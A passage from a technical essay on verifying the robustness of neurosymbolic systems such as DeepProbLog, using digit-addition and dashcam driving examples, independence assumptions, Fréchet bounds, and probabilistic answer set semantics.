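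Verifiers can also tighten bounds by splitting the perturbation set into pieces. In the first example, suppose one piece contains the images with a braking output from 0.60 to 0.75 and the other contains those from 0.75 to 0.90. Accelerating then lies in [0.25, 0.40] in the first piece and [0.10, 0.25] in the second. The original circuit gives lower bounds of 0.735 and 0.804, so the overall lower bound rises from 0.654 to 0.735. More pieces would bring it closer to 0.816. *Branch and bound* methods repeat such splits wherever the bounds are still too loose. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* applies this method to probabilistic properties of networks and proves that its algorithm is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. Splitting makes the calculation longer, since the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

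### Solvers that look for a counterexample

Solver-based verifiers instead translate the network and the claim into constraints and check whether any input in the perturbation set breaks the claim. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the claim holds for the network as encoded in the constraints. Marabou, a leading tool, uses *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which combines logical case distinctions with arithmetic. Other tools use *mixed-integer linear programming*, which optimizes a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers.

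The case distinctions make these methods precise but slow. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0, and the network is linear once we know which happens at every ReLU. If thirty ReLUs are undecided, there are up to $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. A good solver rules out many at once, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs.

Researchers had already used solvers to verify systems that mix networks with symbolic parts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider argued that existing tools could handle only a handful of properties. They designed a language for claims about the inputs and outputs of one or several networks, and they use Marabou to solve the resulting SMT problem. Such a language could express the claim that whenever the detector reports a red light, the action selector chooses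 to brake. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, addresses programs that contain both learned components and ordinary code. Its tool also translates the claim for Marabou.

Manginas and colleagues argue that neither approach can verify probabilistic logical reasoning, because the languages lack a general reasoning engine and a formal treatment of probability. This describes the tools fairly, but the obstacle does not seem fundamental. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems* (2024) notes that solver-based work mostly considers deterministic models and cannot certify a nondeterministic system. DeepProbLog is deterministic in this sense, because for a given image its network and circuit compute the same probability every time. Once the rules are a circuit, a solver could in principle check whether that probability can fall below 0.5, and Manginas and colleagues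 say that their framework is compatible in principle with Marabou. But the version of Marabou they used did not support softmax or some of the indexing operations in the combined graph.

Another option is to change the network, as Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) do in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. They study networks made of logic gates instead of multiplications, which a solver for purely logical formulas can check. The solver can also check global robustness, which is not tied to the neighbourhood of a single image. This approach does not help someone who already uses an ordinary network.

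### Adding up digits under perturbation

Manginas and colleagues first tested their method on digit addition, where they could enlarge the reasoning task without changing the network. The network has two convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in the image, and two linear layers. It recognizes 98% of MNIST's 10,000 test images. The team combined these images into sums of two to six digits, using each image once per sum length, which gave 5,000 sums of two digits but only 2,000 of five. The radius, which is the most any pixel could change, was 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01.

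They compared interval bound propagation through the whole system with a hybrid. The hybrid uses the same interval method for the network and then gives the polynomial to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, which searches for the exact extremes on the box. The comparison therefore isolates the cost of approximating the rules, and leaves open how much precision both methods lose inside the network. At a radius of 0.001, they obtained these results, with the bounds for the correct sum averaged over the test set:

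| Digits | Bounds, intervals throughout | Bounds, solver for the rules | Verified, intervals throughout | Verified, solver for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The intervals get looser as the circuit grows. At five digits their average width is 0.242, compared with 0.197 for the solver, and the method that needs less computation verifies about 33 fewer of the 2,000 sums (1.64 percentage points), which is a small loss for most purposes.

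The drop from 90.60% to about 77% seems to occur mainly because longer sums contain more images that can fail. If each image passed independently with probability 0.9518, all the images in a sum would pass 90.6% of the time for two images, 86.2% for three, 82.1% for four and 78.1% for five. These figures are all close to the solver's results. Some longer sums fail before any perturbation, since a network with 98% accuracy reads all five digits correctly only about 90% of the time.

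The two methods presumably give different bounds because the compiled circuit contains subtractions, such as 1 − *p* for "this digit is not a 3". If the circuit only added and multiplied non-negative numbers, raising any neural output could only raise the result, so interval arithmetic would find the exact minimum and maximum, and the two methods would give identical bounds.

The methods differ much more in speed. Each combination of radius and number of digits had 72 hours of computing time. Interval propagation ran on a single processor thread, while Gurobi could use up to 1,024. At the largest radius, the hybrid verified no sums of five or six digits in that time. At a radius of 0.001, it completed less than 5% of the six-digit sums. Manginas and colleagues conclude from the measured runtimes that their method scales exponentially better.

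Marabou could not process the whole system, so it was used to check only whether the network's classification of a single digit was stable. It took an average of 314 seconds per image over 100 images, which is several orders of magnitude slower than interval propagation through the full system, even though the task was smaller. But Marabou gives an exact answer about the network, which neither of the other methods is designed to give, so five minutes per image might be acceptable when only a few very important images need checking.

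### Frames from a dashboard camera

The second experiment uses ROAD-R, a set of 22 dashcam videos with labels for what happens on the road. Manginas and colleagues kept only frames that fit the driving rules: either the car moves forward with no red light and no stopped car ahead, or it stands still with a red light or a stopped car ahead. This excludes, for example, a car waiting for a pedestrian on an otherwise clear road. Taking one frame every two seconds left 3,143 examples, and a fifth of them, about 629, served as the test set.

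Each frame has 240 × 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 input numbers, compared with 784 for a digit image. The object detector and the action selector each have four convolutional and two linear layers, and their accuracies on the test frames are 97.2% and 96.3% respectively. The table gives the share of frames for which the verifier proved that the rules hold with a probability above 0.5. The middle column gives the radius in brightness levels, assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that a stored image has the usual 256 levels per colour.

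| Radius | Largest change, in brightness levels | Verified frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.00% |

Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame at every radius. This is expected because interval propagation performs the same operations however wide the starting intervals are.

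On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039, and even the largest radius in the table is only about a quarter of that. Other common ways of scaling pixels make the change smaller still. If the network receives pixel values exactly as a camera stores them, the perturbation set contains infinitely many images, but the original is the only one the camera could have stored. The guarantee can still apply to frames that software has resized, because averaging blocks of sixteen pixels, for example, turns a one-level change in one original pixel into a change of a sixteenth of a level. It does not cover glare, rain or a slightly different camera angle, all of which change many pixels by much more. For the digits, the radius of 0.001 in the digit table is also about a quarter of a level, and the largest radius tested, 0.01, is about two and a half levels.

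The zero in the last row means that the verifier could not rule out a rule violation for any frame when the input changes by a quarter of a level, not that such a change would cause one. The driving circuit is small, so nearly all of the looseness comes from the networks, and Manginas and colleagues report that the hybrid with Gurobi gave almost the same results here. Every linear layer adds up many intervals as if they could all take their worst values at once, which may not be possible for any actual image. Attacks on the same frames would help to distinguish fragile networks from loose bounds.

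Manginas and colleagues suggest two ways to verify robustness to larger perturbations. One is to bound the network's outputs more tightly, with methods such as symbolic interval propagation. The other is *certified training*, which trains a network to have good provable bounds as well as to give right answers. They expect certified training to increase the verifiable radius substantially, although it requires retraining the networks.

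Research on both tighter bounds and solvers continues in 2026. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which is about machines such as self-driving cars, cites the solver-based work of Xie and colleagues and Beta-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with splits at individual neurons. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) observes that guarantees for learned systems often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. Interval propagation avoids much of that computation, but it still relies on every assumption in the polynomial, including the one that lets the circuit multiply the probabilities of "no red light" and "no car in front".

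## What does the bound assume about how the symbols depend on each other?

The driving circuit computes the probability of a clear road by multiplying the probability of no red light by the probability of no car in front. The result is correct only if, for the given image, knowing whether there is a red light would not change the probability of a car. The object detector does not output how the two are related, so the program has to make an assumption, and every bound computed from the circuit depends on it.

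### Outputs that move together, symbols that occur together

"Dependence" can mean two things here, and better verification helps with only one of them.

Suppose that over some perturbation set the braking output stays at 0.47 and the accelerating output at 0.53. Changing the image raises the red-light output from 0.6 to 0.8 while lowering the car-in-front output from 0.8 to 0.6 at the same rate. A verifier that has only the two separate ranges must allow for both outputs being 0.8 at once. Its lower bound on the probability that the rules hold is then 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.491, so the image fails. But no image in the set produces that pair. For the pairs that do occur, the probability of a clear road is at least 0.08, so the probability that the rules hold is at least 0.512 and the image should pass.

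This relation between outputs is a property of the networks, which the verifier can analyze. Manginas and colleagues note that their tools can bound the final probability directly from the pixels, without first computing a range for each output. A method that tracks shared pixels could then rule out the impossible pairs. However, their experiments use interval propagation, which still loses the relation.

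Symbols can also depend on each other when the image is fixed. Suppose a foggy frame shows a red glow that is either a traffic light or the tail lights of a car, with equal probability. The right outputs are 0.5 for a red light and 0.5 for a car in front. Exactly one of the two is there, so the road is certainly not clear, but the circuit gives a clear road a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is the polynomial's exact value, so a tighter verifier would also return 0.25.

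Independence is easier to defend for MNIST digit addition, where the images in a sum are unrelated. It would be less safe for a form that one person filled in by hand. If that person's 1s look like 7s, two unclear digits are probably both 1s or both 7s, so they sum to 2 or 14. A program that treats the digits as independent and gives each reading a probability of 0.5 assigns a probability of 0.5 to a sum of 8.

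### Three probabilities from the same four outputs

The programmer also decides how braking and accelerating are related. With outputs of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, the probability that the rules hold was 0.724 when the two actions were alternatives in one annotated disjunction, and 0.497 when all four symbols were independent. Under independence, the probability that the car does both or neither is 0.42.

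A programmer could also keep the facts independent but treat "exactly one action" as known evidence. The solver then divides by the probability of that evidence, 0.58.

| Treatment of the two actions | Calculation | Probability that the rules hold |
|---|---|---|
| alternatives of one annotated disjunction | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.724 |
| independent facts, "exactly one" is part of the query | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.497 |
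| independent facts, "exactly one" is evidence | 0.497 / 0.58 | 0.857 |

All three rows use the same image and networks, but only the middle row falls below the 0.5 threshold. The first row is the natural choice for these networks because both action outputs come from one softmax.

### Dropping the independence assumption

For a different image, the outputs are 0.6 for accelerating, 0.4 for braking, 0.4 for a red light and 0.3 for a car in front. Under independence, the probability that the rules hold is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.652. We can see how much this result depends on the independence assumption by finding which other probabilities are compatible with the same four outputs.

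For two statements *A* and *B* with probabilities *p* and *q*, the limits are known as the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p,\, q)$$

$$\max(p,\, q) \;\le\; P(A \text{ or } B) \;\le\; \min(1,\; p+q)$$

The probability that both statements are true is highest when the less likely one is true only when the other is, and lowest when the two overlap as little as possible. If *p* and *q* are 0.7 and 0.6, the overlap must be at least 0.3, because otherwise the probability that at least one statement is true would exceed 1.

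In the driving example, the probability of "red light or car in front" can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The rules fail when the car accelerates despite either of these hazards. If the probability of a hazard is 0.4, hazards could occur only when the car brakes, which also has probability 0.4, and the rules would never fail. If it is 0.7, a hazard could be present whenever the car accelerates, and the rules would fail with probability 0.6. The probability that the rules hold can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 1.0. The table gives a joint distribution for each extreme alongside the independent one, and all three agree with the four outputs.

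| Action | Road | Lowest | Independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | red light and car | 0 | 0.048 | 0.3 |
| brake | red light only | 0 | 0.112 | 0.1 |
| brake | car only | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0 |
| brake | clear | 0.3 | 0.168 | 0 |
| accelerate | red light and car | 0 | 0.072 | 0 |
| accelerate | red light only | 0.4 | 0.168 | 0 |
| accelerate | car only | 0.2 | 0.108 | 0 |
| accelerate | clear | 0 | 0.252 | 0.6 |
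| **rules hold** | | **0.4** | **0.652** | **1.0** |

In the last column, the car brakes exactly when there is something to brake for. The dashcam data follow the same pattern, because Manginas and colleagues kept only frames in which the car moved when the road was clear and stood still when it wasn't. If we take the outputs as estimates of such a frame's labels, the rules hold with probability 1. The circuit's 0.652 then comes from the independence assumption and is little evidence of how well the car drives.

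A bound verified under independence is thus a claim about one joint distribution for each image, the product distribution. For some images, the independence assumption doesn't affect the verdict. For example, the outputs that gave 0.724 allow values from 0.7 to 0.9, all above the threshold. The Fréchet interval for "A and B" is as wide as the smallest of *p*, 1 − *p*, *q* and 1 − *q*, so if either output is 0.99, the choice of dependence can change the result by at most 0.01.

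For the driving rules, a bound that needs no assumption about dependence is easy to write down. The rules can fail only if the car accelerates, and only if there is a red light or a car in front, so

$$P(\text{rules hold}) \;\ge\; \max(b,\; 1 - r - c)$$

where *b*, *r* and *c* are again the outputs for braking, a red light and a car in front. A verifier could bound the right-hand side over the perturbation set instead of the polynomial, at about the same cost. The price is that fewer images pass. One of the earlier examples had a braking output between 0.42 and 0.80, a red-light output between 0.6 and 0.7 and a car-in-front output of 0.5. It narrowly passed under independence, with a lower bound of 0.507. Without that assumption, the lower bound is 0.42 and the image fails.

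### Nilsson's linear program

Working out the extremes by hand becomes impractical with more symbols and more complicated rules. Nilsson (1986) proposed a logic in which the truth value of a sentence is its probability. For sentences built from a finite number of yes-or-no symbols, like the driving rules, his method finds the tightest limits on the probability of a query. It treats the probability of every possible world as an unknown. If $w_\omega$ is the probability of world $\omega$, and sentences $f_1, f_2, \dots$ have the known probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the limits for a query *q* are the solutions of

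$$\min \text{ and } \max \;\sum_{\omega \models q} w_\omega \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\omega} w_\omega = 1, \quad w_\omega \ge 0, \quad \sum_{\omega \models f_i} w_\omega = p_i$$

Every expression is a sum of the unknowns, so these are linear programs, which standard software can solve. The driving example has eight unknowns, one for each row of the table, and the programs return 0.4 and 1.0.

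The known sentences can also be compound. In an example from *Lp* (2013), *P* has probability 0.6 and "if *P* then *Q*" has probability 0.8. The conditional is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false, so that case has probability 0.2. This leaves a probability of 0.4 that *P* and *Q* are both true. *P* is false in the remaining 0.4, and *Q* could be true in all, some or none of it, so the probability of *Q* lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

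The number of unknowns doubles with every additional symbol. *Compressed Constraints in Probabilistic Logic and Their Revision* (2013) warns that even moderate problems can become too large for exact methods, and proposes merging worlds by giving irrelevant symbols a third value, "don't care". *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013) points out that stopping Nilsson's procedure early doesn't help, because it yields no information until it finishes.

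A user who wants a single number can pick the distribution with the greatest entropy, roughly the most evenly spread one that fits the constraints. When the constraints fix only the probabilities of the individual symbols, this is the product distribution, which treats the symbols as independent and again gives 0.652 for the car. Independence is a guess, though it may seem neutral when we know nothing about how the symbols are related. The rules hold with probability 0.652 only if that guess is right, and a safety guarantee should presumably not depend on it.

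Assuming nothing about dependence can make the bounds much wider. In *Logical Credal Networks*, Qian, Marinescu and colleagues (2021) give the example of two statements whose probabilities both lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The probability that exactly one is true lies between 0.42 and 0.58 if the statements are independent, but can be anything from 0 to 1 without any assumption about dependence. Qian and colleagues consider the wider interval uninformative for most purposes, and also not what people usually have in mind when they write such a program.

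Nilsson's linear programs cannot express independence, which in general requires nonlinear equations such as $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$, as *Deterministic Bayesian Logic* notes. Qian and colleagues use these nonlinear equations and let the program's sentences determine which symbols may depend on each other. In one of their examples, two friends have different smoking habits with a probability of at most 0.2, and each person's cancer risk depends on whether that person smokes. Tim's smoking may therefore depend on his friends' smoking, but once we know whether he smokes, his cancer is independent of everything else in the program. The exact calculation still takes time exponential in the number of symbols.

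### Choosing an assumption for each connective

In the logic programs of Ng and Subrahmanian (1992), statements carry probability intervals instead of single numbers, and these intervals can be combined without assuming independence. Sato and Kameya place this work in the same tradition as Nilsson's, which treats probabilities as constraints. The hybrid probabilistic programs of Dekhtyar and Subrahmanian (1997) let the programmer choose a dependence assumption for every "and" and every "or".

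This would be useful for the car. Suppose it picks its action at random, with the softmax outputs as the probabilities. The action selector has access only to the image, so its random choice can't depend on anything about the road that the image leaves open. The "and" between the action and the state of the road can then safely use independence. There is no such argument for the "or" between a red light and a car in front, where drivers queue at red lights. For the image with outputs 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the choices for this "or" have the following effects:

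| Red light and car in front | P(red light or car) | P(rules hold) |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.58 | 0.652 |
| never together | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| a car only when there is a red light | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| relation unknown | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.76 |

The range in the last row is much narrower than 0.4 to 1.0, and all of it lies above 0.5. One justified independence assumption is enough for this image to pass.

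Calculating bounds one connective at a time can lose information that Nilsson's linear program keeps. If a red light has probability 0.4, the Fréchet bounds applied to "red light and no red light" give a range from 0 to 0.4. The linear program returns 0, because no possible world satisfies that statement. Calculating one connective at a time therefore has the same weakness as interval propagation when a symbol occurs more than once.

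A programmer may also know something specific about a dependence. Lukasiewicz's *Probabilistic Logic Programming* gives each rule an interval for the probability of its conclusion given its conditions. Suppose tests have shown that the car brakes with a probability of at least 0.9 when there is a red light. Then the probability that there is a red light and the car accelerates is at most 0.04, and the probability that it accelerates towards another car is at most 0.3. The rules therefore hold with a probability of at least 0.66, slightly more than under independence. But the calculations become harder, and Lukasiewicz shows that some restricted problems that are easy for ordinary logic programs are NP-hard for programs with these intervals.

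### Can independent outputs express real uncertainty?

DeepProbLog and many similar systems treat their basic choices as independent once the input is fixed. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Most of the debate is about training, but the assumption also affects which networks can pass a verification test.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this assumption using a traffic light with a red and a green lamp, and the rule that the two are never on together. Suppose that, given an image, only the red lamp or only the green lamp is on, with equal probability. If the network outputs 0.5 for each lamp and the outputs are treated as independent, both lamps are on with probability 0.25, so the rule holds with probability 0.75. To raise this to 1, the network has to set one of the outputs to 0, which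 rules out one of the two possibilities without evidence.

They prove more generally that an independent distribution satisfies a rule with probability 1 exactly when the outputs equal to 0 or 1 are enough to guarantee the rule by themselves. Each symbol with an output strictly between 0 and 1 can turn out either way, whatever the others do, so every combination of these symbols has some probability and must satisfy the rule. For digit addition with a known sum, the network must therefore assign probability 1 to a single value for each digit, even when several pairs of digits would fit.

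The theorem implies that a certificate can reject a network that correctly assigns 0.5 to both red and green, yet accept one that is confident in red without good reason. Verifying that the traffic-light rule holds with a probability of at least 0.99 means verifying that the product of the red and green outputs never exceeds 0.01. If the red output is 0.5, the green output can be at most 0.02.

The system could remove the forbidden case by conditioning on the rule. Two outputs of 0.5 would then give a probability of one third each to "only red", "only green" and "neither". van Krieken and colleagues argue that this does not help in training, where the network learns by increasing the unconditioned probability of the rule. It does not help a verifier with this query either, since any rule has probability 1 given that it holds.

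Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, trace the problem to the training data. They represented the lamps with MNIST images, a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off", and trained on 3,200 examples labelled only with whether the rule held. Two independent outputs learned to recognize all four combinations almost perfectly. When they removed the examples with both lamps on, the bias appeared, and the model reported both lamps as off for every image pair. A single softmax over the four combinations did badly even with the full data, giving all the permitted pairs the same reading.

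They also argue that independent choices need not limit what a program can express. In DeepProbLog, the rules can derive dependent symbols from independent choices. The foggy frame, for example, needs only one choice, about where the red glow comes from:

```
nn(m_glow, [X], S, [traffic_light, tail_lights]) :: source(X, S).
red_light(X) :- source(X, traffic_light).
car_in_front(X) :- source(X, tail_lights).
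```

If each source has probability 0.5, a red light and a car in front each have probability 0.5, exactly one of them is present, and a clear road has probability 0. A compiler can turn this program into a circuit as before, so the verification method needs no changes. But the programmer has to anticipate the dependence, and the network has to learn a new symbol. With a softmax over all combinations, the programmer would not have to anticipate the dependence, but ten yes-or-no symbols would already require 1,024 outputs. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires acknowledge that, for languages with a finite vocabulary, independent choices with rules cannot represent every distribution.

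van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, accept that added choices can express dependence. They object that the programs in shared benchmarks are fixed and contain no such additions. They also consider the traffic-light task too easy, because the examples with both lamps on show the network exactly what "on" looks like. In their own task, the network sees two digits, each a 0 or a 1, and learns only whether they differ. These labels fit equally well if the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. All 20 of their training runs solved the task, and 11 of them had swapped the digits.

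If the label says only that two binary digits differ, a model that reflected this ambiguity would give 0.5 to "0, then 1" and 0.5 to "1, then 0". Independent outputs cannot do this. Setting each output to 0.5 gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, so the probability that the digits differ drops from 1 to 0.5. The 2025 paper proves that independent models can express every mixture of the combinations that fit the labels only if the true combination has at most one alternative, and that alternative differs from it in a single symbol. This example fails the condition because the alternative differs in both digits.

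A softmax over all four combinations can express the ambiguity, and it learned to do so with a training objective that rewards an even spread over the combinations that fit the label. On the digits, its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 55 for the independent model. But on the traffic-light task, the softmax model got only 76% of the lamp readings right, while the independent model got 99.9%. A third design, which predicts the second symbol after the first, did well on both tasks, but with a different training objective for each.

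These results are compatible. Independent outputs work well when the labels and rules determine the symbols, but they cannot represent the ambiguity that remains when the labels and rules do not. Researchers still disagree about which situation is typical. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a working-group paper from a French workshop, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) call independence "a modelling choice" and not a general requirement. They think the limits apply only where a system imposes separate, independent predictions. The driving system does impose them for the red light and the car in front. van Krieken and colleagues name self-driving cars with a partly blocked view as a case where the true distribution does not factorize.

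The Fréchet bounds would protect a certificate for such a car against a wrong assumption about how its symbols are related, as long as the individual outputs are right. They give no protection in the 11 runs with swapped digits. Those networks' confident outputs make the Fréchet interval narrow, so a verifier could prove a high probability for "the digits differ" whether or not it assumes independence, even though the network misreads both digits.

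## What is bounded when the rules allow several answers, or none?

In the driving and digit programs, a total choice fixes the truth of every other atom. Cozman and Mauá give a three-line program in which it doesn't:

```
0.3::insomnia.
sleep :- not work, not insomnia.
work :- not sleep.
```

Suppose a program has two rules. A person sleeps if they are not working and have no insomnia, and works if they are not sleeping. With insomnia, which has probability 0.3, the person cannot sleep and therefore works. Without insomnia, the rules allow either working or sleeping. Even if a network supplied a perfect probability for insomnia, there would be no single probability that the person works until someone decided how to treat the case without insomnia.

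### Cycles through "not"

To test whether a set of atoms is a *stable model*, we assume that exactly those atoms are true. We delete every rule containing a "not" condition that is false under this assumption, then delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, because they are true. The set is a stable model if the atoms that follow from the resulting rules alone are exactly the atoms in the set.

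Suppose there is no insomnia and we assume that only `work` is true. Then "not work" is false, so the rule for `sleep` disappears. "Not sleep" is true, so the other rule makes `work` a fact. This matches our assumption, so the set is stable. The set containing only `sleep` is stable for the same reason. If we assume both, both rules disappear and nothing follows, and if we assume neither, both atoms follow. Neither result matches its assumption, so there are exactly two stable models.

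The test also rules out circular support. For example, if Ann smokes whenever Bob does and Bob smokes whenever Ann does, the only stable model is the one in which neither smokes.

Some cycles have no stable model at all. Cozman and Mauá discuss this pair of rules:

```
headache :- cold.
cold :- not headache.
```

If there is no headache, there is a cold and therefore a headache. If there is a headache, nothing supports the cold, and without the cold nothing supports the headache. This cycle contains one "not", while the cycle between sleep and work contains two. An odd number of "not"s in a cycle is a common reason a program has no stable model. Another is a *constraint*, a rule with nothing before the ":-". For example, `:- a, b.` forbids *a* and *b* from being true together.

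DeepProbLog does not accept cycles through "not", as Geh, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023) note in *dPASP*, but programmers often write them on purpose. In *answer set programming*, a style of logic programming built on stable models, they describe a problem so that each stable model is one solution. *SMProbLog* (Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) uses such cycles to represent debates in which two arguments attack each other, so that accepting either one means rejecting the other.

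### Three readings of one program

The *credal semantics* leaves the open case open. It considers every probability distribution that gives each total choice its usual probability and divides that probability among the stable models in any way whatever. A query then has a lower and an upper probability:

$$\underline{P}(q) = \sum_{\theta \,:\, q \text{ true in every stable model of } \theta} P(\theta), \qquad \overline{P}(q) = \sum_{\theta \,:\, q \text{ true in some stable model of } \theta} P(\theta)$$

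For `work`, the total choice with insomnia adds 0.3 to both sums. The choice without insomnia adds 0.7 only to the upper sum, so the interval is [0.3, 1]. Azzolini and Riguzzi (2024) describe an equivalent definition in *Probabilistic Answer Set Programming with Discrete and Continuous Random Variables*. If we repeatedly sample total choices, the lower probability is the long-run fraction of samples in which the query is true in every stable model, and the upper probability is the fraction in which it is true in at least one.

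The *maximum-entropy semantics* splits the probability of each total choice equally among its stable models:

$$P(q) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,\frac{N_q(\theta)}{N(\theta)}$$

Here $N(\theta)$ is the number of stable models of $\theta$, and $N_q(\theta)$ is the number in which *q* is true. For `work`, this gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.65. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) use this reading in *NeurASP*, a language that attaches neural networks to answer set programs.

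The division by $N(\theta)$ is easy to overlook because it makes no difference in the usual benchmarks, such as digit addition, where each total choice has one stable model. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) gives a formula that adds up the products of network outputs without this division. Applied literally to the insomnia program, the formula would give `work` a probability of 1 and `sleep` a probability of 0.7, although the two exclude each other.

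The *well-founded semantics* uses a third truth value, "undefined". It starts with nothing decided, then repeatedly marks atoms as true if a rule already establishes them and as false if no rule can still support them. Any remaining atoms are undefined. Without insomnia, neither `sleep` nor `work` can be decided before the other, so both stay undefined.

| Reading | `work` | `sleep` |
|---|---|---|
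| credal | between 0.3 and 1 | between 0 and 0.7 |
| maximum entropy | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| well-founded | true 0.3, undefined 0.7 | false 0.3, undefined 0.7 |

The well-founded semantics cannot reason by cases, so it can give a different answer from the credal semantics even though the two look similar here. Cozman and Mauá show this with a map-colouring problem. Five points each need one of three colours, and connected points need different colours. Point 2 is red, point 5 is green, and a line between points 4 and 5 exists with probability 0.5. There is one valid colouring if the line exists and two if it doesn't. Point 3 is red in all of them, so its credal probability of being red is exactly 1, but the well-founded semantics leaves its colour undefined with probability 1.

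Cozman and Mauá prefer the credal semantics, partly for this reason and partly because a probability of "undefined" is hard to interpret. Probability is supposed to express uncertainty about whether something is true or false, and "undefined" adds a second kind of uncertainty. The well-founded semantics has the advantage of assigning a distribution to every program, including those with no stable model.

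The well-founded model is also useful for verification, however "undefined" is interpreted. Any atom that is true in the well-founded model is true in every stable model, and any atom that is false in it is false in every stable model. So if every total choice has a stable model, the probability that an atom is true in the well-founded model is at most its credal lower probability. A proof that this probability stays above 0.5 would also prove that the credal lower probability does, just as a relaxation with looser bounds can still prove a property of a network.

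The maximum-entropy value always lies inside the credal interval, but its position depends on how much detail the program contains. Suppose a programmer adds that people who work do so either at home or at an office:

```
home :- work, not office.
office :- work, not home.
```

Without insomnia there are now three stable models, and the person works in two of them. The probability of `work` rises from 0.65 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.77, although the new rules contain no information about whether anyone works. If the programmer instead distinguishes between sleeping in a bed and on a sofa, the probability falls from 0.65 to 0.53. The credal interval stays at [0.3, 1] in both cases.

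### Bounds over a perturbation set

Now suppose a network estimates the probability of insomnia from a recording, and a verifier has bounded its output *p* between 0.2 and 0.4 over the perturbation set. The maximum-entropy probability of `work` is $p + (1-p)/2 = 0.5 + 0.5p$, and its lower credal probability is *p*.

| Quantity for `work` | Range over the perturbation set | Always above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
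| maximum-entropy probability | 0.6 to 0.7 | yes |
| credal lower probability | 0.2 to 0.4 | no |
| credal upper probability | 1 | yes |
| well-founded probability of "true" | 0.2 to 0.4 | no |

The same network and rules pass or fail depending on the reading. The pass under maximum entropy shows very little about the network, because $0.5 + 0.5p$ is above 0.5 for every positive *p*, so any network whose output is never exactly 0 would pass. The result comes entirely from the equal split, which neither the rules nor the data support. A similar cycle could occur at a junction where each of two cars goes if the other waits. An equal split there would assume that the other driver waits half the time.

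A cautious guarantee has to hold for every perturbed input and for every way of dividing the probability among the stable models. It therefore takes the minimum of the lower probability:

$$\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \underline{P}(q \mid x')$$

For a query that should be unlikely, such as a collision, the corresponding quantity is the maximum of the upper probability. The minimum of the *upper* probability would show only that, for each input, at least one way of dividing the probability is favourable.

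For `work`, the combined interval runs from 0.2 to 1. With *p* fixed at 0.3, the rules alone make the interval 0.7 wide, and the perturbation adds the other 0.1. A tighter verifier or a more robust network could remove at most that 0.1. Narrowing the interval further requires more rules, or data about what people without insomnia do.

The verification method needs little change. Habib and colleagues assume one model per total choice in their proof that output numbers can replace the network, but the proof still works if we change "the model" to "the set of stable models".

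The stable models of a total choice do not depend on the probabilities, so each of these sums multiplies $P(\theta)$ by a fixed number. That number is 0 or 1 for the lower and upper probabilities, and a fraction such as 1/2 for maximum entropy. The network outputs enter only through $P(\theta)$, so the sums are multilinear in the outputs, and their extremes over a box lie at its corners, as before. In principle, a verifier could propagate intervals through a circuit for the lower probability just as it does for the driving polynomial.

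### Two classifiers that disagree

Geh and colleagues give a neural example of the same problem. Two digit classifiers, *f* and *g*, read the same image. Under the rules, at least one of them is right, and they cannot both be right if they disagree. A total choice has one stable model if the classifiers agree and two if they disagree, with a different classifier being right in each.

Suppose *f* gives "3" a probability of 0.9 and *g* gives it 0.6. Both select "3" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is the lower probability that the digit is a 3. At least one selects it with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, which is the upper probability. The maximum-entropy value is 0.75, the average of 0.9 and 0.6.

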